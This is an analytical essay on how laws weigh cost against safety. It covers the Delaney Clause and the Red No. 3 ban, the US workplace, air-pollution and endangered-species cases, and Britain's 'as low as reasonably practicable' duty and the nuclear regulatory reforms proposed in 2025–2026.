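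Red No. 3 took much longer. This cherry-red dye, common in sweets and icing, was first allowed in American food in 1907. In 1990 the FDA ended its use in cosmetics and in drugs applied to the skin because male rats that ate large amounts had developed thyroid tumours. The dye's approval for cosmetics was only provisional, so the FDA could let it lapse. Its approval for food and swallowed drugs had been permanent since 1969, and the FDA left that in place for almost 35 more years.

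The FDA revoked the remaining approvals for Red No. 3 in January 2025, in response to a petition from the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI) and other groups. According to its order in the Federal Register (2025), the tumours in male rats probably arise because high doses of the dye raise a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rats are much more sensitive to this than people. Female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not develop the tumours. The dose that had no effect on the male rats' thyroids was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and the FDA put the highest human intake at 0.25. The margin is therefore about 140, although the order gives 210. The FDA concluded that the dye met the general safety standard and that the rat tumours were "of limited relevance to humans". In a public statement, the FDA (2025) went further, saying that the way the dye causes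 cancer in rats "does not occur in humans".

None of this prevented the ban on Red No. 3. In 1987, the D.C. Circuit had declined to decide whether the clause covered the dye if it caused cancer only indirectly, through a hormone. The FDA had accepted an argument for exempting selenium on similar grounds in 1973. In 2025 it rejected the argument for Red No. 3, partly because nobody had established the exact mechanism, but mainly because it now read the clause as making the mechanism irrelevant. It also refused to convene an advisory committee, saying that the finding of cancer in rats left no scientific judgement to make.

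Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and makers of ingested drugs have until 18 January 2028. More bans may follow, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported at least one other pending petition against colours under the clause.

### Repeal it or keep it?

Both sides can use Red No. 3 to support their case. Critics of the clause see a clear example of a ban that protects nobody and still makes companies spend money on reformulation. They also object that the clause singles out cancer. The Congressional Research Service records their argument that a pesticide could be lawful while posing a greater risk than a banned carcinogen, because it damaged health in some other way. Critics add that many natural foods contain larger amounts of carcinogens than any additive does.

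Supporters reply that people do not want carcinogens added to their food, however small the risk, and that officials can do much less about natural carcinogens. They also think the cost is low. Faber (2026), in *EWG testimony before the Health Subcommittee*, argued that manufacturers have thousands of additives to choose from, so losing a handful linked to cancer would not make food more expensive. Congress took a similar view of colours in 1960. The argument is more persuasive for a red dye than for a preservative that prevents food poisoning.

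The better argument for the Delaney Clause is that it makes it easier for outside groups to get a slow FDA to act. CSPI (2026) complains that the agency often takes years or decades to respond to a safety concern, and cites the delay over Red No. 3. Under the general safety rule, an outside group has to win an argument about how large a risk is, while under the clause it needs only a sound study showing cancer in animals. But Red No. 3 also shows that an absolute rule can achieve little without a deadline. The FDA had accepted by 1990 that the dye caused cancer in rats, yet it did not ban the dye in food until it faced a petition and, in CSPI's account, pressure from a 2023 California law.

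Repealing the clause would change less than either side tends to suggest, because the general safety rule would remain. Repeal would allow only those carcinogenic additives whose risk the FDA considers negligible, so the choice depends largely on how far one trusts the FDA's estimates. Its reasoning on the six flavourings and Red No. 3 looks sound, and the health gain from banning them is probably close to nothing. The clause is worth more as protection against a badly wrong estimate in the future, and no one can say how often that will happen.

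By late 2026 Congress had not repealed the Delaney Clause, and the ongoing dispute was over which substances count as additives. Substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) do not, and companies may decide for themselves that a new ingredient is GRAS. Faber told Congress that companies, not the FDA, had approved nearly 99 percent of new food chemicals since 2000. A Senate bill introduced in 2025 would deny GRAS status to any substance found to induce cancer, using a definition similar to Delaney's, according to Covington's *Senators Introduce Bill That Would Fundamentally Reshape FDA's GRAS Framework* (2025).

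The *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (House of Representatives, 2026), proposed in April 2026, would instead narrow the clause's reach by changing a definition, as Congress did for pesticides in 1996. The definition of an additive would exclude "common food ingredients", meaning anything that people ordinarily ate as food before 1958 and any substance derived from it. It would also override state food laws, including bans like the one California passed on Red No. 3 before the FDA acted. In August 2026 CHLPI (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, still called the proposal a draft.

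## What happened to other American laws that kept costs out?

Between 1970 and 1973 Congress passed three major laws, on workplaces, air pollution and endangered species. Four of their main provisions required protection without telling officials to weigh costs against benefits. Far more money was at stake than with cosmetic dyes, and industries and agencies soon asked the courts to interpret the provisions as allowing officials to consider costs.

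### Toxic substances at work

Two provisions of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 govern limits on toxic materials. One requires the Secretary of Labor, who acts through OSHA, to choose the limit that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee will suffer "material impairment of health", even after a working life of exposure. The other defines any standard under the Act as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment".

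OSHA built its cancer policy on the first passage. It presumed that a carcinogen had no safe dose unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit at the lowest level the industry could meet and still survive. In 1978 it applied this policy to benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many plastics that causes leukaemia at high doses, and cut the limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but its policy didn't require such evidence.

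The Supreme Court threw out the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens relied on the word "safe" in the definition. He wrote that people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe, so "safe" cannot mean "risk-free". Before OSHA could act, it therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it. Workplaces contained thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and Stevens feared that without this requirement OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit.

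Stevens also relied on a change Congress made to the bill. An early version promised that no employee would suffer "any" impairment of health. Senator Peter Dominick asked whether employers in Florida would have to protect their staff from mosquitoes, and the Senate changed "any" to "material". The government argued that this excused OSHA from preventing minor illnesses, but not from preventing small chances of serious ones. That seems the more natural reading, because "material" describes how bad an illness is, not how likely it is. Stevens had a better argument when he pointed out that OSHA required no medical checks below 0.5 parts per million, although its theory implied that some workers would still be at risk there and its consultant had found the checks affordable.

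Stevens declined to set a number for "significant", but he gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. OSHA nevertheless took its benchmark of one death per 1,000 workers from the second example.

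An industry witness had estimated that existing benzene exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life that comes to 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000, which is half the later benchmark. OSHA had refused to rely on this estimate and pointed to a study of about 600 workers with heavier exposure, which found seven more leukaemia deaths over 25 years than expected. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with its own estimates of the risk.

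The Benzene case left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits once it had found a significant risk. The textile industry raised that question over cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. About 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or 1 in 12, had its most disabling form. OSHA estimated that its new dust limits would cost $656.5m, and the industry argued that the agency had to show a reasonable relationship between that cost and the benefits.

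The Court disagreed by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Cotton Dust case. Justice William Brennan wrote that the plain meaning of "feasible" was "capable of being done". He held that Congress had already balanced costs and benefits by putting workers' health above all other considerations except those that would make protecting it unachievable, so OSHA had no authority to strike a different balance.

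Together the two rulings created a two-stage test. OSHA must first show that a risk is significant, then reduce it as far as is feasible.

The benzene figures show how much the feasibility standard can differ from cost-benefit analysis. Meeting the limit would have cost about $1,390 per protected worker in rubber manufacturing and $82,000 in oil refining, counting equipment and the first year's operation. If the limit removed a 1-in-2,000 risk of death for each worker, rubber companies would pay about $2.8m for each death avoided and refiners about $164m. A regulator using cost-benefit analysis could easily impose the limit on rubber companies but not on refiners. Under the feasibility standard, both would have to comply if the risk was significant and they could survive the expense.

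### Hazardous air pollutants

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 told the EPA to list the most dangerous air pollutants and limit emissions of each at a level that "provides an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, this could mean banning all emissions and shutting down whole industries. Listing a pollutant also started a short deadline for regulating it, which gave the EPA a reason not to list pollutants. In two decades the agency listed eight and set standards for seven. Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, blamed the slow pace on a basic dispute over which factors the EPA could consider and what level of risk was acceptable.

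The dispute culminated in a case about vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastic. The EPA did not want to close the industry, so in 1976 it required the emission cuts that the best available controls could achieve. It proposed stricter limits in 1977 after environmentalists sued, then withdrew the proposal in 1985 because of its cost. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the law barred the EPA from considering cost at all and required it to forbid emissions if it could not identify a safe level.

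Neither side won outright in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). The opinion came from Judge Robert Bork, who had argued the textile industry's side in the Cotton Dust case. He held that the EPA had wrongly used cost and feasibility to determine what was safe, but also that a safe level need not be a risk-free one. The EPA had to take two steps:

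1. Decide what level of risk is acceptable, looking only at health. The D.C. Circuit later summarised this as deciding "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live".
2. Decide how much further to go to provide an ample margin of safety, this time with cost and feasibility in view.

Suppose the EPA decides that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and a factory exposes its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 5,000. The factory must halve the risk whatever that costs. The EPA may consider cost only when deciding whether to require an extra margin of safety, such as a risk of 1 in 100,000.

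The court did not explain how to choose that level. Benzene was the first carcinogen the EPA regulated under the ruling. Travis (1988) reports that the agency proposed four different figures for acceptable risk, including separate ones for storage tanks and for vents at chemical plants. In 1989 the EPA settled on a presumption that the most exposed person should face a risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000, and it aimed to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

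In 1990 Congress redesigned the programme. It listed 189 pollutants by name, so the EPA no longer had to prove a case against each one before acting. For large sources, the agency now starts from what the cleanest existing plants achieve. In an industry with at least 30 plants, the minimum standard for existing plants is the average performance of the best 12 percent. If an industry has 100 plants and the cleanest 12 emit an average of 5 kilograms per tonne of product, the others must match that figure. The EPA may not relax this minimum because of cost, but it must consider cost before demanding anything stricter.

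Within eight years of setting a technology standard, the EPA must check how much risk remains. If the most exposed person still faces a cancer risk above 1 in a million, the agency must decide whether to tighten the standard, and Congress let it keep using the two steps from the vinyl chloride ruling to do so. The EPA missed many of its deadlines, but by 2004 it had issued 96 technology standards covering 174 types of source. The new section let the agency require known controls while it worked out the risk, which was the hardest question and the one it had to settle first under the old section.

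The 1990 law also lets the president exempt a plant for two years at a time if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security calls for an exemption. In April 2025 President Trump used this power to give dozens of coal plants two more years to meet a 2024 rule on mercury and other toxic metals. His finding that the technology was unavailable was open to serious doubt, because many plants already had the equipment that such rules require.

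### National air quality standards

The Clean Air Act handles widespread pollutants such as ozone and fine particles differently. The EPA sets a nationwide limit on the amount of each in outdoor air, at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". It must review each limit at least every five years.

Trucking companies, manufacturers and several states sued after the EPA tightened the limits for ozone and fine particles in 1997. They argued that cost was relevant even to a health law, because expensive standards could close factories and so harm people's health. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia noted that other parts of the Clean Air Act explicitly told the EPA to consider cost. He wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", and so would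 not have granted such an important power through a word like "requisite".

The ruling allowed the EPA to leave some risk in place. Scalia read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer added that the EPA could reject a limit that would do more harm to health than it prevented. Since nobody has established a harmless level of fine particles, the agency still has to decide how much risk to leave. An official who privately thinks a stricter limit is too expensive can call the evidence for it too uncertain, and a court will have trouble detecting the real reason.

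States can openly consider cost when they carry out the standards. Each writes a plan for meeting the limits and can choose the cheapest mix of controls on factories, vehicles and power stations. Congress has also given the most polluted areas longer to comply, up to 20 years for ozone in Los Angeles under the 1990 amendments.

Presidents can also let cost affect the timing of a new limit, even though *Whitman* kept cost out of the choice of the number. In September 2011 President Obama had the EPA withdraw a stricter ozone limit it was about to issue, citing the burden on a recovering economy. The agency did not tighten the limit until 2015.

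The fine particle limit has come under similar pressure. In February 2024 the EPA lowered it from an annual average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. A separate economic analysis, which the agency could not use in choosing the limit, estimated net benefits of up to $46bn in 2032. After the change of administration, the EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the limit. In November 2025 it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the limit down, arguing that the agency had cut short the thorough review the Act requires. States challenging the limit had also argued that the EPA should have weighed the cost of reopening the standard early. *Whitman* did not squarely answer that argument, because it concerned the level of a standard.

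In January 2026, starting with a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing fine particles and ozone, arguing that its earlier figures had given a false impression of precision. It continued to report companies' costs in dollars. The change cannot lawfully affect the level of a national air quality standard, because the EPA may not consider either figure when setting one. But it matters for the many other rules in which the EPA weighs costs, because officials can easily treat a benefit with no dollar value as if it were worth nothing.

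### Endangered species

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 imposed an absolute duty to protect endangered species rather than people. Section 7 required every federal agency to "insure" that nothing it authorised, funded or carried out would "jeopardize the continued existence" of an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat.

The duty soon threatened to stop the Tellico Dam, which the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, had been building since 1967. In 1973 a zoologist, David Etnier, discovered a three-inch fish called the snail darter in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, and local opponents of the dam sued. A district judge agreed that the dam would probably threaten the fish's survival but refused to stop the work. The dam was about 80 percent complete, and abandoning it would waste some $53m.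 He objected that the plaintiffs' reading of the law would require a court to halt a finished dam if someone found an endangered species the day before it opened.

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that result in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), although Congress had already spent more than $100m on the dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, found that the language of section 7 "admits of no exception" and that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". An earlier law had told agencies to protect habitats only "insofar as is practicable", but Congress dropped all such qualifications in 1973. A House committee had called the value of vanishing species "incalculable" because they might hold undiscovered cures. On that view, officials could not weigh a species against a dam because they did not know what they would be losing.

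TVA's best evidence was that Congress had kept paying for the dam after learning about the fish. Committees in both chambers had written that the Act should not stop the dam. Burger answered that legislators who vote for a budget may assume the agency will spend the money lawfully, and that Congress had to change the law if it wanted to exempt the dam.

It did so in two stages. In 1978 Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, soon nicknamed the "God Squad" because it could allow an extinction. Six senior federal officials sit on it, along with one person from each affected state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), it may normally grant an exemption only if it finds that:

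- the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative;
- its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action;
- it matters to a region or the nation; and
- the applicant has followed the rules in good faith.

The committee considered Tellico first and unanimously refused an exemption. Its economic review had found that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Cost-benefit analysis and the absolute rule therefore both favoured stopping the dam, but Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee and his allies in Congress secured separate legislation exempting it, as EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* recounts. Biologists moved the fish to other rivers, where it survived, and the government took it off the endangered species list altogether in 2022.

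The committee's demanding tests made exemptions rare for decades. The committee granted one in 1979, for a dam in Wyoming, and another in 1992, for timber sales in Oregon. On 31 March 2026, it exempted oil and gas activities across much of the Gulf of Mexico. The exemption covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and work on a single lease can last 40 years.

The committee acted under section 7(j), a provision it had never used before, under which it "shall" grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security. Secretary Pete Hegseth made that finding while the United States was at war with Iran. He blamed environmentalists' lawsuits for threatening the energy supply, Brown reported for the Associated Press. Government scientists had concluded in 2025 that drilling without precautions could jeopardise the Rice's whale, of which about 51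 remain. They had also identified precautions that let drilling continue, such as measures to prevent ships from striking whales.

So the Act had not stopped drilling in the Gulf. Hegseth acknowledged this but thought it necessary to "eliminate the threat" that a court would strike down the scientists' opinion and halt work. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* reports that the committee treated its usual tests as irrelevant once he had made his finding. The committee ordered the existing precautions to continue, but the Harvard analysts found it unclear how anyone could enforce them under the Act.

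The ordinary exemption route resembles a strict cost-benefit analysis, in which an applicant must show that no alternative is adequate. The national security route replaces that test with one official's judgement about the nation's needs. It may suit an emergency in which a committee has no time to study alternatives. It is much harder to justify for leases that will last decades, where it was used to remove a legal risk that had not materialised.

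By the end of November 2026, the courts had not settled whether the exemption was lawful. In June a judge dismissed a suit over the 2025 scientific opinion because the exemption had made it moot, according to *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after 'God Squad'* (Farah, 2026). The committee's notice had directed challenges to the exemption itself to the federal appeals courts for the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, as quoted in the American Energy Association's *Petition for Review* (2026). Three rulings in November dismissed challenges that opponents had filed in district courts. The last, on 23 November, held that Congress had reserved such cases for the appeals courts, according to *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026), an article on an animal advocacy website. Related cases were pending in the Fifth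 Circuit.

### Four ways of making room for cost

| Provision | What cost may not decide | Where cost comes in | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace toxins | Whether reducing a significant risk is worth the expense | Whether the industry can survive | Judicial reinterpretation |
| Hazardous air pollutants | The minimum technology standard and the acceptable risk | Any stricter requirement | Redesign by Congress |
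| National air quality standards | The level of the limit | State plans and deadlines | Retention |
| Endangered species | Whether a project may jeopardise a species | The exemption committee | Formal exemption |

The patterns overlap. Judges reinterpreted the air toxics law before Congress redesigned it, and the redesigned law has a national security exemption. The air quality standards have kept their original wording, but a president who dislikes the cost of a new limit can delay it or ask a court to remove it. Courts refused to rewrite the species law, and its formal exemption stayed narrow for almost half a century, until the government bypassed the usual tests.

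## What does "as low as reasonably practicable" require in Britain?

Under British safety law, an employer can defend leaving a risk in place on grounds of cost, but the employer has to prove that defence, and the courts have made it hard to prove. Lawyers and regulators have argued for more than seventy years about how strongly the law should favour safety over cost.

### A defence the employer must prove

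The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a widow sued the Board after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed her husband, a miner. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of such roadways secure unless they could show that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board pointed to the cost of propping up roadways in general. The Court of Appeal found for the widow because the Board had not proved that securing this particular roadway was not reasonably practicable.

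Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must, before any accident happens, weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The law excuses the owner only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the same phrase to almost every employer. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 imposes a similar duty towards everyone else their work affects. Regulators usually call this duty ALARP. The Act does not define "reasonably practicable" or mention gross disproportion.

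Breaking either duty is a crime. Under section 40 of the Act, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, but only on the balance of probabilities. The Court of Appeal upheld this unusual rule in 2002, partly because employers know better than prosecutors what they could have done. An employer can be guilty even if nobody was hurt. After bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease were found in the cooling towers of the Science Museum in London, the same court held in 1993 that prosecutors did not have to prove that any had escaped into the air outside.

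In Britain, once there is a real and foreseeable risk, gaps in the evidence about precautions count against the employer. This is almost the reverse of the American position after the Benzene case, under which OSHA had to show that a risk was significant before it could tighten a limit.

The two countries also differ on whether a struggling firm may do less. An American feasibility standard requires no more than an industry can survive. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, ignores an operator's ability to pay and holds large and small firms to the same standard, according to its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

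### Good practice before arithmetic

Few employers make the calculation that Asquith described. For a familiar hazard, such as a factory saw, inspectors ask whether the employer follows relevant good practice, meaning the controls that normally satisfy the duty in similar circumstances. ONR tells its inspectors not to demand the best practice in the world.

Codes of practice that a regulator has approved carry the most weight. A defendant who ignored one has to show that they met the law in some other way. Regulators' guidance ranks next, followed by standards from bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and then unwritten industry custom. An employer may use a different method, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not usually accept one that protects people less.

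For most employers, ALARP works much like a fixed standard. The people who wrote the code have already weighed cost against risk, and an employer cannot override their judgment with its own calculation.

For a new kind of plant, or a very dangerous one, good practice is only a starting point. The operator lists the options, beginning with the safest, and explains why it rejected any of them. ONR reduces this to asking what more the operator could do and why it should not do it.

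Good practice also changes as technology improves. ONR expects the owners of old plants to compare them with modern standards, but accepts that some upgrades are not reasonably practicable. It may excuse an owner from improving a plant that is certain to close within about ten years. A company that builds a copy of a recent low-risk reactor can generally rely on the arguments ONR has already accepted for the original.

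### Three regions of risk

In the 1980s Sir Frank Layfield chaired a public inquiry into plans for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE did so in 1988 and extended the guidelines to all industries in 2001. They divide risks into three regions, and ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) repeats the boundaries between them.

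| Region | Worker's yearly risk of death | Public's yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

Risks in the top region are too high even for people used to dangerous work, such as deep-sea fishing or mining. Risks in the bottom region resemble the everyday risks of crossing a road or taking a train. HSE calls the middle region "tolerable" because people put up with these risks to get some benefit, and expect someone to keep reducing them.

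The upper boundary for workers, a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, is not very protective by itself. It comes to about 1 in 25 over a 40-year career, roughly forty times OSHA's benchmark for a significant risk, which is 1 in 1,000 over a whole working life. But while OSHA's benchmark marks where regulation begins, the British duty applies in all three regions, so an employer has to take a cheap and obvious precaution even against a risk of one in ten million.

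ALARP is a legal requirement and the risk regions are regulators' policy, so a plant can satisfy one and fail the other. An old nuclear plant may pose an unacceptable risk even after its operator has done everything reasonably practicable. The operator of a new plant may be breaking the law by neglecting a cheap improvement, even though the plant's risk is broadly acceptable. ONR will devote far more attention to the old plant.

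### When is a cost grossly disproportionate?

Suppose 50 workers each face a 1 in 5,000 risk of death per year, which puts them in the middle region. A measure costing £1.5m would halve that risk for the plant's remaining 25 years.

- Without the measure, the expected number of deaths is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01 a year.
- The measure avoids half of that, which is 0.005 deaths a year or 0.125 over 25 years.
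- At £2m for each death avoided, the benefit is £0.25m.
- The cost is therefore six times the benefit.

A regulator using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure. Under ALARP, whether the employer must take it depends on the disproportion factor. At a factor of 3, the employer must spend up to £0.75m on a benefit of this size, so the measure is not required. At a factor of 10, the limit rises to £2.5m, and the employer must take the measure.

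No statute sets the factor, and ONR acknowledges there is no definitive legal guidance on it. The usual figures come from John Locke, a former head of HSE, who gave them to the Sizewell B inquiry. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is higher. On Locke's figures, the employer in the example can refuse the measure because the people at risk are workers.

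The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent panel appointed by the government, reports that a different convention has developed in the nuclear industry. The factor is 10 at the top of the middle region and 1 at the bottom. Whether the employer of the 50 workers must pay then depends on how the factor falls between those points. If it falls linearly with the risk, it is about 2.8 at a risk of 1 in 5,000, and the employer can refuse. If it falls by 3 for every tenfold drop in risk, it is about 7.9, and the employer must pay. This sensitivity is a good reason for the rule that arithmetic alone cannot settle a case.

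Operators also have some room to argue about what to count. They may include the profit they lose by shutting down to install a measure, unless the plant was going to shut down anyway. On the benefit side, they should usually add the cost of cleaning up after an accident to the value of the lives at stake. They may not count costs that fall on a neighbouring company's site. ONR does not think it has the legal authority to consider national benefits such as low-carbon electricity or "keeping the lights on".

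### Too lax for Brussels, too strict for Lord Mance

The European Commission thought the British duty was too weak. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work". It let governments relieve employers of responsibility only for unforeseeable events outside their control, or for exceptional events that they could not have prevented even with all due care. The Commission argued that Britain also let employers use cost as an excuse, which the directive did not allow. It read the directive as making employers answer for any other harm, whether or not they were at fault. Britain replied that its employers escaped liability only in narrow circumstances, which they had to prove.

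The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05) in June 2007. It held that a duty to ensure safety did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive. Because the Commission lost for lack of proof, the judges did not approve every use of cost as an excuse.

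In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered claims from workers in the knitting factories of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who had suffered hearing loss after years of exposure to noise of between 85 and 90 decibels. They relied partly on the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had held that this duty was stricter than the ordinary law of negligence, according to a summary from the UK Supreme Court (2011). The Supreme Court ruled for the employers by three votes to two, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reports. The majority thought employers could reasonably rely until the late 1980s on a 1972 government code that treated 90 decibels as the limit.

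The ruling shows how much following official good practice can protect an employer, even when some workers are harmed at levels the code allowed. It is better known for Lord Mance's remark that gross disproportion was "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". In his view, an employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

Lawyers disagree about whether that remark binds other courts. It came in a case about an older statute, and the main dispute was whether the noise had made the factories unsafe by the standards of the time. But the 1974 Act uses the same phrase, which does not itself require gross disproportion. ONR still applies the test from *Edwards*. If Lord Mance's reading prevailed, the employer in the worked example would have a much better chance of lawfully refusing a measure that cost six times its benefit.

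### Did ALARP become a ratchet?

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, argued in November 2025 that ALARP had become a ratchet in the nuclear industry. It accused companies and regulators of focusing on "as low as" and forgetting "reasonably practicable". Its main example was a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year to someone living near a nuclear site. One millisievert equals 100 millirem, the American unit used earlier.

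ONR had called this dose a Basic Safety Objective, which marked the top of the broadly acceptable region. The number comes from two assumptions. HSE treats a yearly death risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and under the linear no-threshold model, the risk of a fatal cancer is 5 percent per sievert. Dividing 1 in a million by 5 percent per sievert gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv, a year.

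The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv of radiation a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. The legal limit on public exposure is 1 mSv a year. Companies in Canada and Japan typically plan for public doses between 0.1 and 0.3 mSv.

These comparisons show that 0.02 mSv is a very small dose, but whether reducing a dose to that level wastes money depends on what the reduction costs and how many people it protects. Defenders of the old system also pointed out that the objective was only the point at which inspectors should stop asking for more. The Taskforce replied that ONR had described these objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so both companies and inspectors treated them as targets.

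Better evidence of a ratchet comes from 2006, when regulators lowered several of the dose objectives because the industry had reduced its average doses. The regulators' estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed significantly.

Good practice can tighten in the same way if inspectors expect every new plant to match the latest safety feature of the last one. The Taskforce describes how some inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool in a proven reactor design that Hitachi-GE had submitted for British approval. They cited a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original layout after a long and expensive argument.

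The company also added expensive air filters, which reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit, the filters saved each person affected 0.0001 mSv a year. Under the linear model, that cuts each person's risk by 1 in 200 million. Even if 100,000 people had benefited, the filters would have prevented one death every 2,000 years, a benefit worth about £1,000 a year at £2m per death. With a factor of 10, the company would have been justified in spending only £10,000 a year.

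So the test in *Edwards* would almost certainly have excused Hitachi-GE from fitting the filters. The Taskforce's explanation is that companies often find it easier to add a precaution than to argue with the regulator. Companies that do argue can win. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94m and nine months by pressing for less demanding earthquake protection on a new building. ONR has acknowledged that industry and regulators have sometimes interpreted the duty in ways that led to disproportionate results.

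This weakens the case for changing the law, since the worst examples were already unnecessary under the existing test. But an uncertain test may encourage excessive caution. A company that cannot tell whether the factor is 3 or 10 will be tempted to assume 10, especially if it would have to prove its case in a criminal court.

### What the government promised

The Taskforce wanted the legal test to be simply whether a measure was proportionate. Courts and regulators would consider factors including the cost, the size and likelihood of the harm, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity". The Taskforce also wanted ministers to decide how much nuclear risk was tolerable and to direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP, unless there were strong reasons not to.

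The UK government accepted the recommendations in principle, but its detailed plan, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), was more cautious. In the plan, published in March, ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas the Taskforce had wanted to replace the test. They would consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year. An expert panel would report by June on how the nuclear industry should apply HSE's three regions. The government ruled out changes to the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and HSE's framework itself.

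Ministers also promised that the new definition would not reduce the protection of workers or the public. That promise will be hard to keep if the definition is to save much money. A low factor would release employers from some measures that *Edwards* may now require. A high factor would change little in what the law requires, so the savings would have to come from ending precautions that were never legally required, which a clear number could help employers do. Ministers went further in the Taskforce's direction with another reform, saying they would legislate to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth, which it has so far believed it could not do.

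*The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, warns that the Taskforce's new test could affect every dangerous industry that the 1974 Act covers, not just nuclear power. The government has described its definition as a help to nuclear employers, but the phrase it would define applies to everyone from chemical companies to farmers.

### A higher dose before inspectors step in

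ONR published its own proposals on 27 July 2026 in a consultation document on the principles. ONR would rename the Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels", to make clear that they are not targets for companies, and raise several of the doses.

| Who receives the dose, and when | Old level, mSv | Proposed level, mSv |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone off the site, in normal operation, per year | 0.02 | 0.1 |
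| Staff who do not work with radiation, per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Anyone off the site, in a fault the plant must withstand | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Anyone on the site, in a fault the plant must withstand | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets these levels. The legal limits stay the same, and operators still have a duty to reduce doses below the new levels where reasonably practicable. But an operator at 0.09 mSv a year would have little reason to expect anyone to enforce that duty.

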